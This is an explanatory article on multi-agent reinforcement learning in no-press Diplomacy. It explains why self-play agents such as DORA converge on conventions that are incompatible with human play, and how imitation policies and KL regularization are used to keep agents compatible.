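# Human-regularized self-play in Diplomacy, and the tension between novelty and human compatibility

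## The game of Diplomacy and what self-play can guarantee

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, each commanding a European power in the years before the First World War. Researchers have written programs for it since the 1980s. Self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself, has produced programs stronger than any human at chess and Go. In Diplomacy, it produced agents that played well with their own copies but could not cooperate with human players. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presented one of these agents, DORA.

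### Orders, support and scoring

The board divides Europe into 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain supply centers. Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey start with three centers each, Russia with four, and each center maintains one army or fleet. A power that controls 18 centers wins outright. Under Wizards of the Coast's *Diplomacy Rules* (2008), chance decides only which power each player gets at the start.

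On every turn, each player secretly writes one order for each of their units, and all the players reveal their orders together. A unit may hold its province, move to a neighboring one or support another unit, and a fleet at sea may also convoy an army across the water. Every unit has a strength of one, and a province has room for only one unit. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. If France orders an army from Paris to Burgundy and Germany orders one there from Munich, the two bounce and neither enters. If a second French army, in Marseilles, supports the move from Paris, France has a strength of two against one and takes the province. Italy can prevent this by attacking Marseilles from Piedmont, because an attack on a supporting unit normally cuts the support even when the attack fails.

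A support order is for one particular move and works only if the other unit makes that move. In the rulebook's example, an army in Bohemia is ordered to support the army in Munich in moving to Silesia, but the army in Munich moves to Tyrolia instead. The support fails, and it does not become defensive support. Players may support the units of other powers, which is the main way to help an ally, so much of the cooperation in the game consists of two players writing matching orders in secret. Their orders are unlikely to match by luck. Anthony and colleagues estimate that there are between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders on a turn, compared with fewer than 100 moves in chess.

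In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate privately before each turn, and their promises are not binding. No-press Diplomacy, also known as gunboat, forbids messages, so players signal through their orders. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe some of the customs in *No Press Diplomacy*. A player can use a support order to propose an alliance, or propose a draw by ordering units to convoy to Switzerland, which no unit may enter. Where the software accepts invalid orders, Russia can order an army in St. Petersburg to support an attack from Paris on London, far out of the army's reach, to suggest that France turn on England. The rules don't give these orders their meanings, so the signals work only among people who already know them.

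Many games end without a winner, since the other players often combine to stop whoever is close to 18 centers. The rulebook divides a draw equally among the survivors. The other common system is sum-of-squares scoring, in which a player with C centers receives C² divided by the sum of the squares of everyone's centers. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses it for most of its results. Suppose four powers survive with 14, 10, 6 and 4 centers. The squares add up to 348, so the scores are 56.3%, 28.7%, 10.3% and 4.6%, whereas an equal division would give each survivor 25%. Seven equally good players average one seventh each, about 14.3%, which is the usual baseline for an agent.

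The seven players' scores always add up to 100%, but any two players can still gain together. If the powers with 10 and 6 centers each take one center from the leader, the count becomes 12, 11, 7 and 4. Their scores rise to 36.7% and 14.8%, while the leader's falls to 43.6%. The two allies still compete with each other over what they have won. Diplomacy is therefore a mixed-motive game, in which players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Anthony and colleagues note that the game is designed so that no player can win without help.

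### What an equilibrium guarantees between two opponents

Chess, Go and two-player poker are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. There is a mathematical reason to trust self-play in such games, and it depends on the concept of an equilibrium. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each position. A best response is a policy that scores highest against fixed policies of the other players. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

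Write f(x, y) for the amount the first player wins on average, and the second loses, when they use policies x and y. Let x\* and y\* form an equilibrium. The second player cannot improve on y\* against x\*, which means that

f(x\*, y) ≥ f(x\*, y\*) for every policy y.

The right-hand side is the value of the game. In a balanced game, where neither side has a built-in advantage or the players take turns at the better side, the value is zero. Whoever plays x\* therefore does not lose on average to any opponent, however skilled or unusual. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time. This policy ties on average with every opponent, so it does not profit from one who always plays rock. An equilibrium policy is safe, but other policies may win more from weak players.

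A game may have many equilibria, and two programs that train separately may find different ones. Between two opponents this does no harm. *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) includes a short proof. Suppose (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria of a zero-sum game. Then

f(x₁, y₁) ≥ f(x₂, y₁) ≥ f(x₂, y₂),

where the first step holds because x₁ is a best response to y₁, and the second because y₂ is a best response to x₂. Exchanging the labels gives f(x₂, y₂) ≥ f(x₁, y₂) ≥ f(x₁, y₁). All four numbers must then be equal, and it follows that (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁) are equilibria too. A program can learn its half of an equilibrium alone and bring it to a match against a stranger who has learned the other half somewhere else.

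Self-play may not reach an equilibrium if the program always switches to the best response to its latest version. In rock-paper-scissors, such a program will cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever. Better algorithms avoid this by averaging over their past policies. With counterfactual regret minimization, the method behind the strongest poker programs that Brown and Sandholm discuss, the average policy over all rounds of training provably approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. With enough computing power and memory, self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind without any record of human play.

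The guarantee disappears with a third player, even if the game is still zero-sum. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) points out that any two-player game, however cooperative, can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player who makes no decisions and loses whatever the other two gain in total. The new game keeps all the difficulties of the original, so Diplomacy's fixed prize does not restore the guarantee.

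Agents can still play well without a guarantee. Brown and Sandholm's program, Pluribus, learned six-player poker by self-play and beat elite professionals, and an exact equilibrium policy of Ganzfried and colleagues beat ten student-built agents in a small three-player poker game. But poker forbids collusion, and Anthony and colleagues point out that players often fold early until only two remain. Diplomacy players constantly need one another's help to carry out a plan, while poker players rarely do.

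### Two ways to take Munich

For example, suppose an Austrian army is in Bohemia, an Italian army is in Tyrolia, and a lone German army is holding Munich, which borders both provinces, without support. Neither attacker can dislodge the German army alone, because an attack fails against a defender of equal strength. They can dislodge it together if one army moves to Munich and the other supports that move. The German army cannot prevent this by attacking the supporter, because an attack from the province under assault does not cut support unless it dislodges the supporting unit.

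The payoffs in this example are invented. Capturing Munich is worth 3 to the power that enters, which gains a supply center, and 2 to its helper, which benefits from a weaker Germany next door. Each cell lists Austria's payoff first.

| | Italy moves to Munich | Italy supports Austria's move |
|---|---|---|
| **Austria moves to Munich** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Austria supports Italy's move** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

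If both move, they bounce off each other and the defender stays. If both support, there is no move to support. The other two cells are equilibria. When Austria moves and Italy supports, Austria would drop from 3 to 0 by changing its order, and Italy from 2 to 0. The same holds with the roles reversed. (There is also an equilibrium in random play, in which each power moves with probability 3/5. It takes Munich only 48% of the time and gives each side 1.2 on average, less than even the helper gets from a firm agreement.)

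Suppose two groups of agents train separately by self-play. In one group the army from Bohemia always enters Munich, and in the other the army from Tyrolia does. Both groups take Munich every time, so their training scores are identical. If an Austria from the first group plays with an Italy from the second, both armies move to Munich and bounce. If an Austria from the second group plays with an Italy from the first, both armies try to support a move that the other doesn't make. In both cases each agent correctly plays its half of an equilibrium, but each scores 0. Swapping strategies between equilibria was harmless in the zero-sum proof, but here it produces a pair of policies that is not an equilibrium.

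*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) treats a convention as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game. Following a convention benefits a player only if the others follow it too. Two conventions are incompatible if the players are no longer in equilibrium when one of them follows the first convention and the rest follow the second. The paper's example is a self-driving car that learns in simulation never to crash into its training partners, then drives on the wrong side of the road in the society it enters.

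Strangers coordinate less well when there are more possible conventions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes hypothetical robots that learn by self-play to swerve left or right when they meet. Robots from separate training runs crash half the time. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), two players get a reward if they both pull the same one of ten identical levers, and strangers who choose at random succeed one time in ten. A Diplomacy game contains many such choices in a row, each with far more than ten options. A failed attack on Munich also warns Germany to defend the province on the next turn, which the table does not take into account.

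More training does not help, because both groups of agents have already solved the problem they were trained on. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) conclude that self-play alone cannot guarantee good results with people in games that involve cooperation, even with infinite computing power and memory. In their clearest example, agents that invent a way to talk among themselves would almost certainly not invent English. *OvercookedV2* (2025), a later study of agents that cook together in a simulated kitchen, describes the same difficulty. Its self-play agents signaled to each other by putting an ingredient on the middle counter, but with an unfamiliar partner they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

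### Learning what people do, and measuring distance from it

If an agent knew whether its partner was more likely to move or to support at Munich, the problem would be easy, because the best response is to support a partner who moves and to move if the partner supports. An agent can't learn this from the rules, but it can from records of human games. Paquette and colleagues assembled 156,468 of these records, 33,279 of them from no-press games, and trained a neural network to predict the orders that people gave. Such a network is called an imitation policy. It is trained by behavioral cloning, which raises the probability the network assigns to the orders a person chose in a given position. Gray and colleagues trained theirs on 46,148 games from one website, using only the orders of players with above-average ratings.

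An imitation policy learns conventions without anyone having to write them down. If people usually let the army from Bohemia enter Munich, the network gives that order a high probability. It also learns human blunders, so copying it is a poor way to achieve strong play. Anthony and colleagues warn that a best response to a policy, including this one, can be arbitrarily poor against any other policy, and real opponents never play exactly as the network predicts.

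A compromise would be an agent that seeks high scores but stays near the imitation policy, and this requires a measure of nearness. The Diplomacy researchers used KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For an agent's policy π and an imitation policy τ in a given position, it is

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / τ(a) ),

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. For each action one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability and the human one, and then averages these logarithms with the agent's own probabilities as weights. The result is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

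Suppose that in Austria's seat at Munich people support Italy 80% of the time, move 15% of the time and hold 5% of the time. An agent that supports with probability 0.50, moves with 0.45 and holds with 0.05 has a divergence of

0.50 · ln(0.50/0.80) + 0.45 · ln(0.45/0.15) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.05) = −0.235 + 0.494 + 0 = 0.259.

| Policy | Support | Move | Hold | KL divergence from human play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
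| Human play (τ) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Mixed agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Always supports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Always moves | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.90 |

The agent that always supports does what people most often do, but its divergence is still above zero because people sometimes choose other actions. The order of the two policies also matters, and exchanging τ and π would make the mixed agent's divergence 0.21. The order used here heavily penalizes an agent for favoring actions people avoid, but only lightly for neglecting some of the things people do. If an action had a human probability of zero, the divergence would be infinite for any agent that ever chose it.

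The penalized objective of the later Diplomacy agents subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the agent's expected score, so the size of the penalty for an unusual order strongly affects whether an agent can play anything new. The penalty rises slowly as orders become rarer. An agent certain to give an order that people give once in a thousand times has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. For an order that people give once in a million times, the divergence is about 13.8, only twice as much.

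## Self-play from scratch and the conventions it reached

A year before they published their penalized agents, Bakhtin and colleagues built DORA (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration) without any human games. Earlier researchers had started their learning agents from imitation policies because nearly all possible sets of orders are useless. Self-play from scratch could fail at Diplomacy because the agent never finds good orders, or because it finds good orders that work only with copies of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA on both a two-player version and the full seven-player game, which helps distinguish these two failures.

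### One training step

DORA has two neural networks. For any position, the policy network gives the probability of each action for each player, where an action is a set of orders for all of that player's units. The value network estimates every player's expected final score.

At each position in a training game, the program samples 250 actions per player from the policy network and keeps the 50 most probable as candidates. In seven-player games, it also keeps at most six candidates per unit, so a power with three units has no more than 18. The candidates define a one-turn game in which each player picks one, the rules determine the next position, and the value network's estimate of that position supplies the payoffs.

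DORA then looks for an equilibrium of this small game by regret matching. Simulated players repeat the turn many times and shift towards the actions that would have paid better. After round t, the regret of a player's action a is

Rₜ₊₁(a) = Rₜ(a) + v(a, others) − Σ σₜ(b) · v(b, others),

where v is the player's payoff, "others" stands for the actions the other players drew in that round, and the sum is the average payoff of the player's current policy σₜ. An action gains regret whenever it would have earned more than that average. In the next round the player chooses only among actions with positive regret, in proportion to it, or at random if there are none. DORA runs 256 rounds.

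In two-player zero-sum games, regret matching has the same guarantee as the poker programs' method. With more players, Gray and colleagues explain, it guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. This weaker condition applies to the record of everyone's joint choices and means that no player would have done better by playing one fixed action throughout.

If a game has several equilibria, chance can decide which of them regret matching finds. In the Munich example, both players begin by choosing at random. Suppose that in the first round Austria moves and Italy supports. When Italy supports, Austria gets 3 for moving and 0 for supporting, an average of 1.5, so its regret is +1.5 for moving and −1.5 for supporting. Italy's regret, calculated the same way, is +1 for supporting and −1 for moving. From the second round on, Austria always moves and Italy always supports. If the first draw had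 gone the other way, the players would have settled permanently on the opposite arrangement.

Once regret matching has produced a policy for every player, DORA updates its estimate of the position s:

V(s) ← (1 − α) · V(s) + α · ( r(s) + γ · Σ σ(a) · V(f(s, a)) ).

The sum runs over all combinations a of the players' candidate actions. σ(a) is the probability of a combination when each player draws independently, and f(s, a) is the position it leads to. The reward is r(s), γ is the discount on later rewards, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the current estimate for Austria is 0.15, and equilibrium play leads to a position worth 0.20 to Austria with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0.10 otherwise. The sum is then 0.17, and with α at 0.1, no reward on this turn and no discount, the estimate rises to 0.152. Because V is a network rather than a list of numbers, training adjusts its weights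 to reduce the squared difference between V(s) and the term in the outer brackets.

The same calculation trains the policy network. Training raises the probability of the actions in the equilibrium, so the network proposes them more often in similar positions. The players then draw their actions from the equilibrium, except that about one time in ten (more often on the first two turns) a player picks a candidate at random. Training can make a lucky first draw persist. If Italy's support was part of the equilibrium once, the policy network is more likely to propose it again, and the value network learns to rate positions as if the support will come.

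Bakhtin and colleagues analyze an idealized version of this procedure that uses a table instead of the networks and considers every legal action. They prove that it converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but they have no such proof for seven players.

### Finding orders that the network does not propose

As described so far, the procedure can only reinforce actions that the policy network already proposes. An early version of the agent, playing France in a two-player game, had an army in Tyrolia, next to the Austrian supply centers. It rated the army as safe because none of the candidate actions it had generated for Austria would both dislodge the army and block its retreat to the east. Human opponents soon found two that did. Austria had six units and more than four million possible actions, about 400,000 of them coordinated, but the program could test only about a thousand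 per position in training. A random search would have found one of the two actions less than 1% of the time.

Double oracle is a standard method for games with too many actions to solve at once. It solves the game for a few actions per player, searches all the actions for the best response to that solution, adds that response to the set, and repeats until no addition helps. Diplomacy has too many actions to search them all, so DORA searches a pool of variations on actions that already have a high probability in the equilibrium. To make each variation, it picks a random place on the map and gives new random orders to the player's units next to that place. In training, it generates 1,000 variations and adds the best one if it raises the player's expected score by more than 0.04.

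Changing a few neighboring orders in an existing action works much better than generating whole actions at random, because it keeps most of a good plan. On the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, the two-player agent reached 927 without double oracle, 956 when double oracle added random actions, and 1,023 when it added locally modified ones. The 96-point gap between the agent with local changes and the one without double oracle corresponds to an expected score of about 63% in a direct match. The final agent found the Austrian attack on Tyrolia with its policy network alone.

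However, double oracle does not help an agent find a different convention, because it changes one player's action while the others keep to the current equilibrium. If Austria always moves to Munich and Italy always supports, changing either army's order alone gains neither player anything, so the method rejects the change. Both players would have to change at once to reach the other arrangement, in which Italy moves and Austria supports.

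### France against Austria

The two-player variant, France vs. Austria, keeps the full map, the ordinary rules and the target of 18 centers, but leaves out the other five powers. Because the game is zero-sum, a player doesn't need to share conventions with its opponent. The number of possible orders is still enormous because each side can grow to 17 units.

DORA played 26 official games, 13 on each side, against five human players ranked between 1st and 29th at this variant on the website webDiplomacy. The players could practice against DORA as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won every game as Austria and averaged 73% as France, for an overall score of 87% with a standard error of 6 points.

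Part of this was luck. Good Diplomacy players have to randomize, and a random choice sometimes happens to suit the opponent's orders. Suppose DORA chooses one action with probability 0.6 and another with 0.4, and the opponent's orders turn out to make them worth 2 and −3. The average is 0.6 · 2 − 0.4 · 3 = 0, so if DORA drew the better action, the 2 points were luck. Bakhtin and colleagues used the value network to estimate this luck on every turn and subtracted it. They had committed to this correction before compiling the results. The adjusted score is 78%, with a standard error of 4 points. Even as France, which usually wins only about a third of games between agents of similar strength, DORA averaged 66%.

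The size of the action space therefore does not explain why self-play failed in Diplomacy. DORA learned to find good orders on the same map, under the same rules, and beat some of the variant's best human players. But Bakhtin and colleagues also trained agents solely to beat a fixed copy of DORA, and the best of these won 90.5% of the time, so an agent can evidently be far from an exact equilibrium and still beat human experts.

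### DORA among strangers

Training for seven players took much more computation because the games are four to five times as long and computing each equilibrium takes about three times as many operations. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore used a smaller network, left double oracle out of an early stage of training, and estimated the sum in the value update from samples. During test games, DORA played out two turns with its policy network before it evaluated a position.

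DORA's main opponent in testing was SearchBot, an agent by Gray and colleagues. SearchBot takes candidate actions from an imitation policy, runs regret matching for the current turn, and assumes that everyone follows the imitation policy afterwards. In 116 anonymous games with people, it had an average score of 26.6%, almost twice an equal share, and it ranked 17th of 901 players on the website.

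These tests use the one-versus-six score, the average share of the game that one agent wins against six copies of another. An evenly matched agent would again score 14.3%. The table also includes DipNet, the imitation network by Paquette and colleagues, and a second run of DORA.

| Agents A and B | One A among six B | One B among six A |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot and DipNet | 49.4% | 0.8% |
| DORA and DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
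| DORA and SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA and a second run of DORA | 7.5% | 3.2% |

SearchBot is a better player than DipNet. It scores far above parity (14.3%) among six DipNets, and a lone DipNet among six SearchBots scores almost nothing. DORA and SearchBot do not fit this pattern. If either were the stronger player, it should score above parity when alone among six copies of the other, but a lone SearchBot scores 1.1% and a lone DORA scores 11.0%.

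The standard error on the 11.0% is 1.5 points, so DORA's true score could be close to an equal share. Even then, skill alone would not explain the results. A lone DipNet scored 0.8% against six SearchBots, while a lone SearchBot scored nearly half against six DipNets. If a similar skill gap had held SearchBot to 1.1% against six DORAs, a lone DORA should also have scored nearly half against six SearchBots, but it scored less than an equal share.

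Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA plays well within an equilibrium very different from the human one. DORA's search computes an equilibrium for all seven players from candidate actions that its own policy network proposes. When the other players are copies of DORA, they are likely to choose these actions. Among SearchBots, DORA may order an army forward expecting support that no other player gives. A lone SearchBot has the same problem among DORAs, since its candidates and forecasts come from human play. The six DORAs can shut it out without identifying it, because their supports match one another's orders.

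This pairing cannot show that conventions are the cause, though, because DORA and SearchBot differ in their networks, training and data, and any of these differences might produce odd results when they play each other.

### Two runs of the same program

Bakhtin and colleagues removed most of these differences by training DORA again with the same algorithm but a different random seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random draws. Neither run used human data. One agent from the original run scored 7.5% against six from the new run (standard error 1.0 points), and one from the new run scored 3.2% against six from the original (standard error 0.7 points).

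This is the strongest evidence in the paper that seven-player Diplomacy has several incompatible conventions. If results depended only on skill, the better of the two agents would score at least 14.3% when playing alone against six copies of the worse one. But both agents scored below that when playing alone, one by nearly 7 standard errors and the other by about 16. Each does better in the majority than alone, as the two groups of agents in the Munich example would.

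Hu and colleagues used the same kind of test, which they call cross-play, on Hanabi, a fully cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can exchange only a limited number of hints. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners, but 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at the fifth color to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint to mean it should play the second. Hu and colleagues reason that agents unable to work with separately trained copies are unlikely to work with agents from another method, let alone with people. Agents that do work with separately trained copies may still do poorly with people. A published Hanabi agent averaged 20.99 with copies that differed only in their seed, but 9.15 with 20 people from a board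 game club.

The two DORA runs may have failed partly or wholly because a network can misjudge positions that never came up in its own training games, and playing with unfamiliar players produces many of these. The comparison cannot separate this problem from conflicting conventions, and the two probably occur together. However, the results for France vs. Austria count against unfamiliar positions as the whole explanation, because DORA easily beat human opponents who had never been part of its training. In the full game, a player also needed help from unfamiliar players.

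Randomness in the search is a less likely explanation. Every copy of an agent runs regret matching separately, and in the Munich calculation two runs could easily produce different results. To check for this in their own agent, Gray and colleagues averaged the policies from independent runs of regret matching on the same position. The average was about as close to an equilibrium as the individual policies were. Those runs shared one imitation policy, which supplied the candidates and the play on later turns. Copies of DORA also share their networks, but the two separately trained DORAs do not.

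It is less clear whether each run reached an equilibrium. Regret matching does not guarantee one in the seven-player game, and Bakhtin and colleagues trained agents to exploit DORA only in the two-player game. They did test five other kinds of agent, including a version of SearchBot with a new network and an agent that began from human play, each against six copies of the original DORA. None scored above 3.2%. This is consistent with an equilibrium, in which no single player can gain by playing differently, but none of these agents had been trained to find DORA's weaknesses.

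Two runs are also a small sample. They are enough to show that self-play can reach incompatible strategies, but not how many such strategies there are or how often two runs would agree. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained eight seeds for each version of an agent for the cooperative game Yokai, because the scores between seeds fell into separate clusters that a smaller number could miss. They also discarded 11 of their 22 versions for playing badly even with their own copies, since two incompetent agents would fail together under any convention. DORA passes an informal version of this check, because the original run beats DipNet and six agents from the second run held one from the original run to half of an equal share.

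Wolski and colleagues also asked whether changing only the seed is a fair substitute for having other people write the program. They varied details of the training code. Pairings between different versions scored 4.85 on average, compared with 4.89 for pairings between seeds of the same version. The result covers one game and one training method, which was designed for coordination with strangers.

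How much seeds disagree depends on how the agents train. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) added a large bonus for keeping the agents' choices random during training. In Hanabi, agents from separate seeds then played almost as well together as with copies of themselves. DORA's training objective has no such bonus, so the gap between its two runs may be wider than self-play has to produce. However, Forkel and colleagues studied only fully cooperative games, and in one of them, Yokai, a bonus large enough to bring every seed to the same policy made that policy extremely poor.

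### How much was lack of skill

DORA's 11.0% among SearchBots probably also reflects some ordinary weakness. Bakhtin and colleagues trained one seven-player agent from scratch for 300,000 updates without double oracle, then for another 60,000 with it.

| Agent trained from scratch | Updates | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without double oracle | 300,000 | 13.6% | 3.5% |
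| With double oracle added | 360,000 | 21.9% | 8.0% |
| DORA | 600,000 | 22.8% | 11.0% |

The extra training more than doubled the score against SearchBot, from 3.5% to 8.0%. It included no human games, so there is no obvious reason for it to have moved the agent towards human conventions. More likely, the agent began to find good orders it had been missing. DORA, which trained for longer, scored 11.0%. A larger DORA with more training might have reached or passed 14.3%, so the 11.0% by itself is weak evidence of incompatible conventions.

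The smaller network seems to matter less. Bakhtin and colleagues retrained SearchBot's networks with the architecture of the seven-player DORA, and this version scored 13.9% against six ordinary SearchBots, which is close to parity. A network of that size can evidently support play at SearchBot's level if it learns from human games. It may still be too small for an agent that learns entirely through self-play, which this control did not test.

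More skill would not obviously have improved the scores between DORA runs with different seeds. Both runs used the same method, and if one had learned less, the other should have benefited. Weak play can explain why DORA did not dominate SearchBot, but not why agents from each run lost badly when outnumbered by agents from the other.

### Why poker was different

Brown and Sandholm started Pluribus, their six-player poker program, from random play and computed its basic strategy in eight days on a single 64-core server, at a cost of about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. They then tested it in two formats that resemble the two seatings in the DORA experiments. In 10,000 hands, one copy of Pluribus played with five professionals and won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the scale of the game). In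 another 10,000 hands, five copies of Pluribus played with one professional at a time and won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Pluribus came out ahead in both formats, whereas DORA did well only when its copies were in the majority.

Brown and Sandholm knew that equilibria computed separately by each player may not be compatible. In their example, the Lemonade Stand Game, players choose places on a ring and try to be as far from one another as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so players who each compute one separately will rarely end up evenly spaced.

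MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, propose an explanation for poker's good behavior. Some games with many players are nearly equivalent to a collection of two-player games, one for each pair, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Let δ be the largest error in anyone's payoff when one replaces the real game with such a collection. Let γ be the most that a player could gain in any of the two-player games by abandoning the strategy from self-play. With n players, a strategy from self-play then earns at most

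(n − 1)γ + 2δ

less among strangers than it did in training. If both quantities are small, each pair of players is close to the two-player zero-sum case, where separately learned equilibria fit together.

MacQueen and Wright checked this on a three-player version of Leduc poker, a game with eight cards. They trained strategies from many random starting points and played them against one another, much like the two runs of DORA. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which limits the loss to 0.026. The limits they calculated were about 2.5 times the worst losses they observed. Both δ and γ were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi. Full Texas hold 'em is too large for the calculation, so they only conjecture that good players keep to a part of the game where both values are low.

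They did not run the test on Diplomacy, but a joint attack shows why the game would be a poor candidate. At Munich, Austria and Italy together gain 5 if their orders match and 0 if they don't. In a collection of two-player games of this kind, anything Austria gained from Italy would be Italy's loss, so their total could rise only through their separate games with Germany. Austria's result against Germany could not depend on Italy's orders. But when two powers in Diplomacy attack a third that neither could dislodge alone, each attacker's result depends on the other's orders.

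## Attempts to keep self-play compatible without a penalty

DORA learned without any human games and developed strange conventions, so an obvious remedy is to start training from an imitation policy. Researchers had done this with two earlier Diplomacy agents, and Bakhtin and colleagues tried it again alongside DORA. But after that start, little in the training kept these agents near human play. Other researchers, working mostly on cooperative games, tried to train good partners for people without using human games.

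### DipNet's cooperation after self-play

Paquette and colleagues further trained DipNet, their imitation network, by reinforcement learning. The same network played all seven powers for about 20,000 updates. Each power earned a point for every supply center it gained and lost a point for every one it lost. At the end of the game, an outright winner received 34 points. If the game was a draw, the survivors divided the 34 points in proportion to their centers.

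The new version was not clearly stronger. It won 14.0% of its games outright when it played alone against six copies of the original, while the original won 6.2% against six copies of the new version, but its skill rating was slightly lower (27.4 against 28.1). Its cooperation changed more than its strength did. Paquette and colleagues ran 1,000 games with the same network in every seat and counted how many support orders went to another power's unit. They called these supports effective if the attack or defense would have failed without them. The last column below is the product of the first two.

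| | Supports given to another power | Share of these that were effective | Effective supports for others, per 1,000 supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no-press games | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11.3 |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% | 7.5 |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 4.8 |

After self-play, DipNet supported other powers more often, but its support was less effective. Conflicting conventions cannot explain this, because every power in these games used the same network. Paquette and colleagues compare the result to the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Simple reinforcement learning also fails to find cooperation in that game. Some of the decline in effectiveness may be harmless, since a support counts as ineffective if the attack would have succeeded without it.

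### Best responses to earlier versions

Anthony and colleagues got much larger gains from reinforcement learning with a method they call best response policy iteration. It also starts from imitation networks. For each player, the program samples some candidate actions c and some sets of orders b₁, …, b_B for the other six players. It then scores every candidate against the same sampled orders:

Q(c) = (1/B) · Σ v( T(s, (c, bₖ)) ),

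where T gives the position that follows from s and v is the value network's estimate for the player. The program plays the candidate with the highest Q. After many games, it trains new networks to predict the chosen actions and the results, and the next round of games uses those networks.

In the simplest version of Anthony and colleagues' method, the latest network supplied the other players' orders. They also tried two forms of fictitious play, in which an agent responds to the average of all earlier strategies. These were meant to prevent rock-paper-scissors cycling, not to keep the agents close to human play. The human influence came from the candidate orders, half of which the program drew from the original imitation policy throughout training. But it chose among the candidates by estimated score alone. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et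 al., 2021) notes that this method, like SearchBot's, had no explicit regularization at that step.

The results suggest that strength against other trained agents did not carry over to human-like players. The first form of fictitious play trains a network to reproduce the average of all the best responses so far. The second trains it on only the latest best response, computed against a mixture of earlier versions. One agent of the second kind scored 22.4% against six of the first, while one of the first kind scored only 4.5% against six of the second. Against six DipNets, the first kind did better, scoring 26.4% to the second kind's 19.4%. One possible reason is that the average in the first method includes responses from early in training, when the opponents still played much like people.

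Scores against DipNet also rose quickly and then leveled off, while scores against a mixture of 15 trained agents kept rising. Higher scores against DipNet were possible, since SearchBot later averaged 49.4% in games against six DipNets, although the two papers scored draws differently. Most of the later training seems to have taught the agents to play against one another.

### Freezing the human proposals

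Bakhtin and colleagues tested the effect of starting from human play more directly. Their agent HumanDNVI began with policy and value networks trained on human games, then learned by self-play as DORA did, but without double oracle. In a second version, the human policy network stayed fixed and generated the candidate actions in every training game. The agent still trained a separate policy network on the equilibria it found, but used it only in test games.

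| Agent | Updates | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanDNVI | 100,000 | 30.6% | 20.5% |
| HumanDNVI | 300,000 | 25.3% | 18.6% |
| With frozen proposals | 50,000 | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| With frozen proposals | 100,000 | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| With frozen proposals | 300,000 | 35.9% | 28.4% |

HumanDNVI's drop from 20.5% to 18.6% could easily be chance, because each figure has a standard error of 2.0 points. The frozen version's drop from 36.3% to 28.4% is about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference, and its drop against DipNet is slightly larger. More self-play therefore seems to have made the frozen agent play worse against human-like opponents. Freezing the proposals made a bigger difference than the length of training. After 100,000 updates, the frozen version scored 34.3% against SearchBot, while the ordinary one scored 20.5%.

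Starting from human play sets the initial policy, but the training targets come only from the current networks and the rules. The Munich example shows when a human start is enough to preserve a convention. Suppose that people playing Italy move to Munich 80% of the time and support Austria otherwise. Supporting Italy then earns Austria 2 · 0.8 = 1.6 on average, while moving earns 3 · 0.2 = 0.6, so training makes Austria support more often. If Italy moved only 55% of the time, supporting would earn 1.10 and moving 1.35. Training would then push Austria towards moving, even if most people in Austria's seat support. Each later update starts from the policy the previous one produced, and nothing pulls it back towards the human games.

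Frozen proposals limit this drift, because the agent in training can choose only among actions that the human network proposes. At Munich, however, people sometimes move and sometimes support, so both actions can appear on Austria's list. Regret matching does not favor the action people choose 80% of the time over the one they choose 15% of the time, so the agent can still settle on a rare human convention, and the value network then learns values that assume it.

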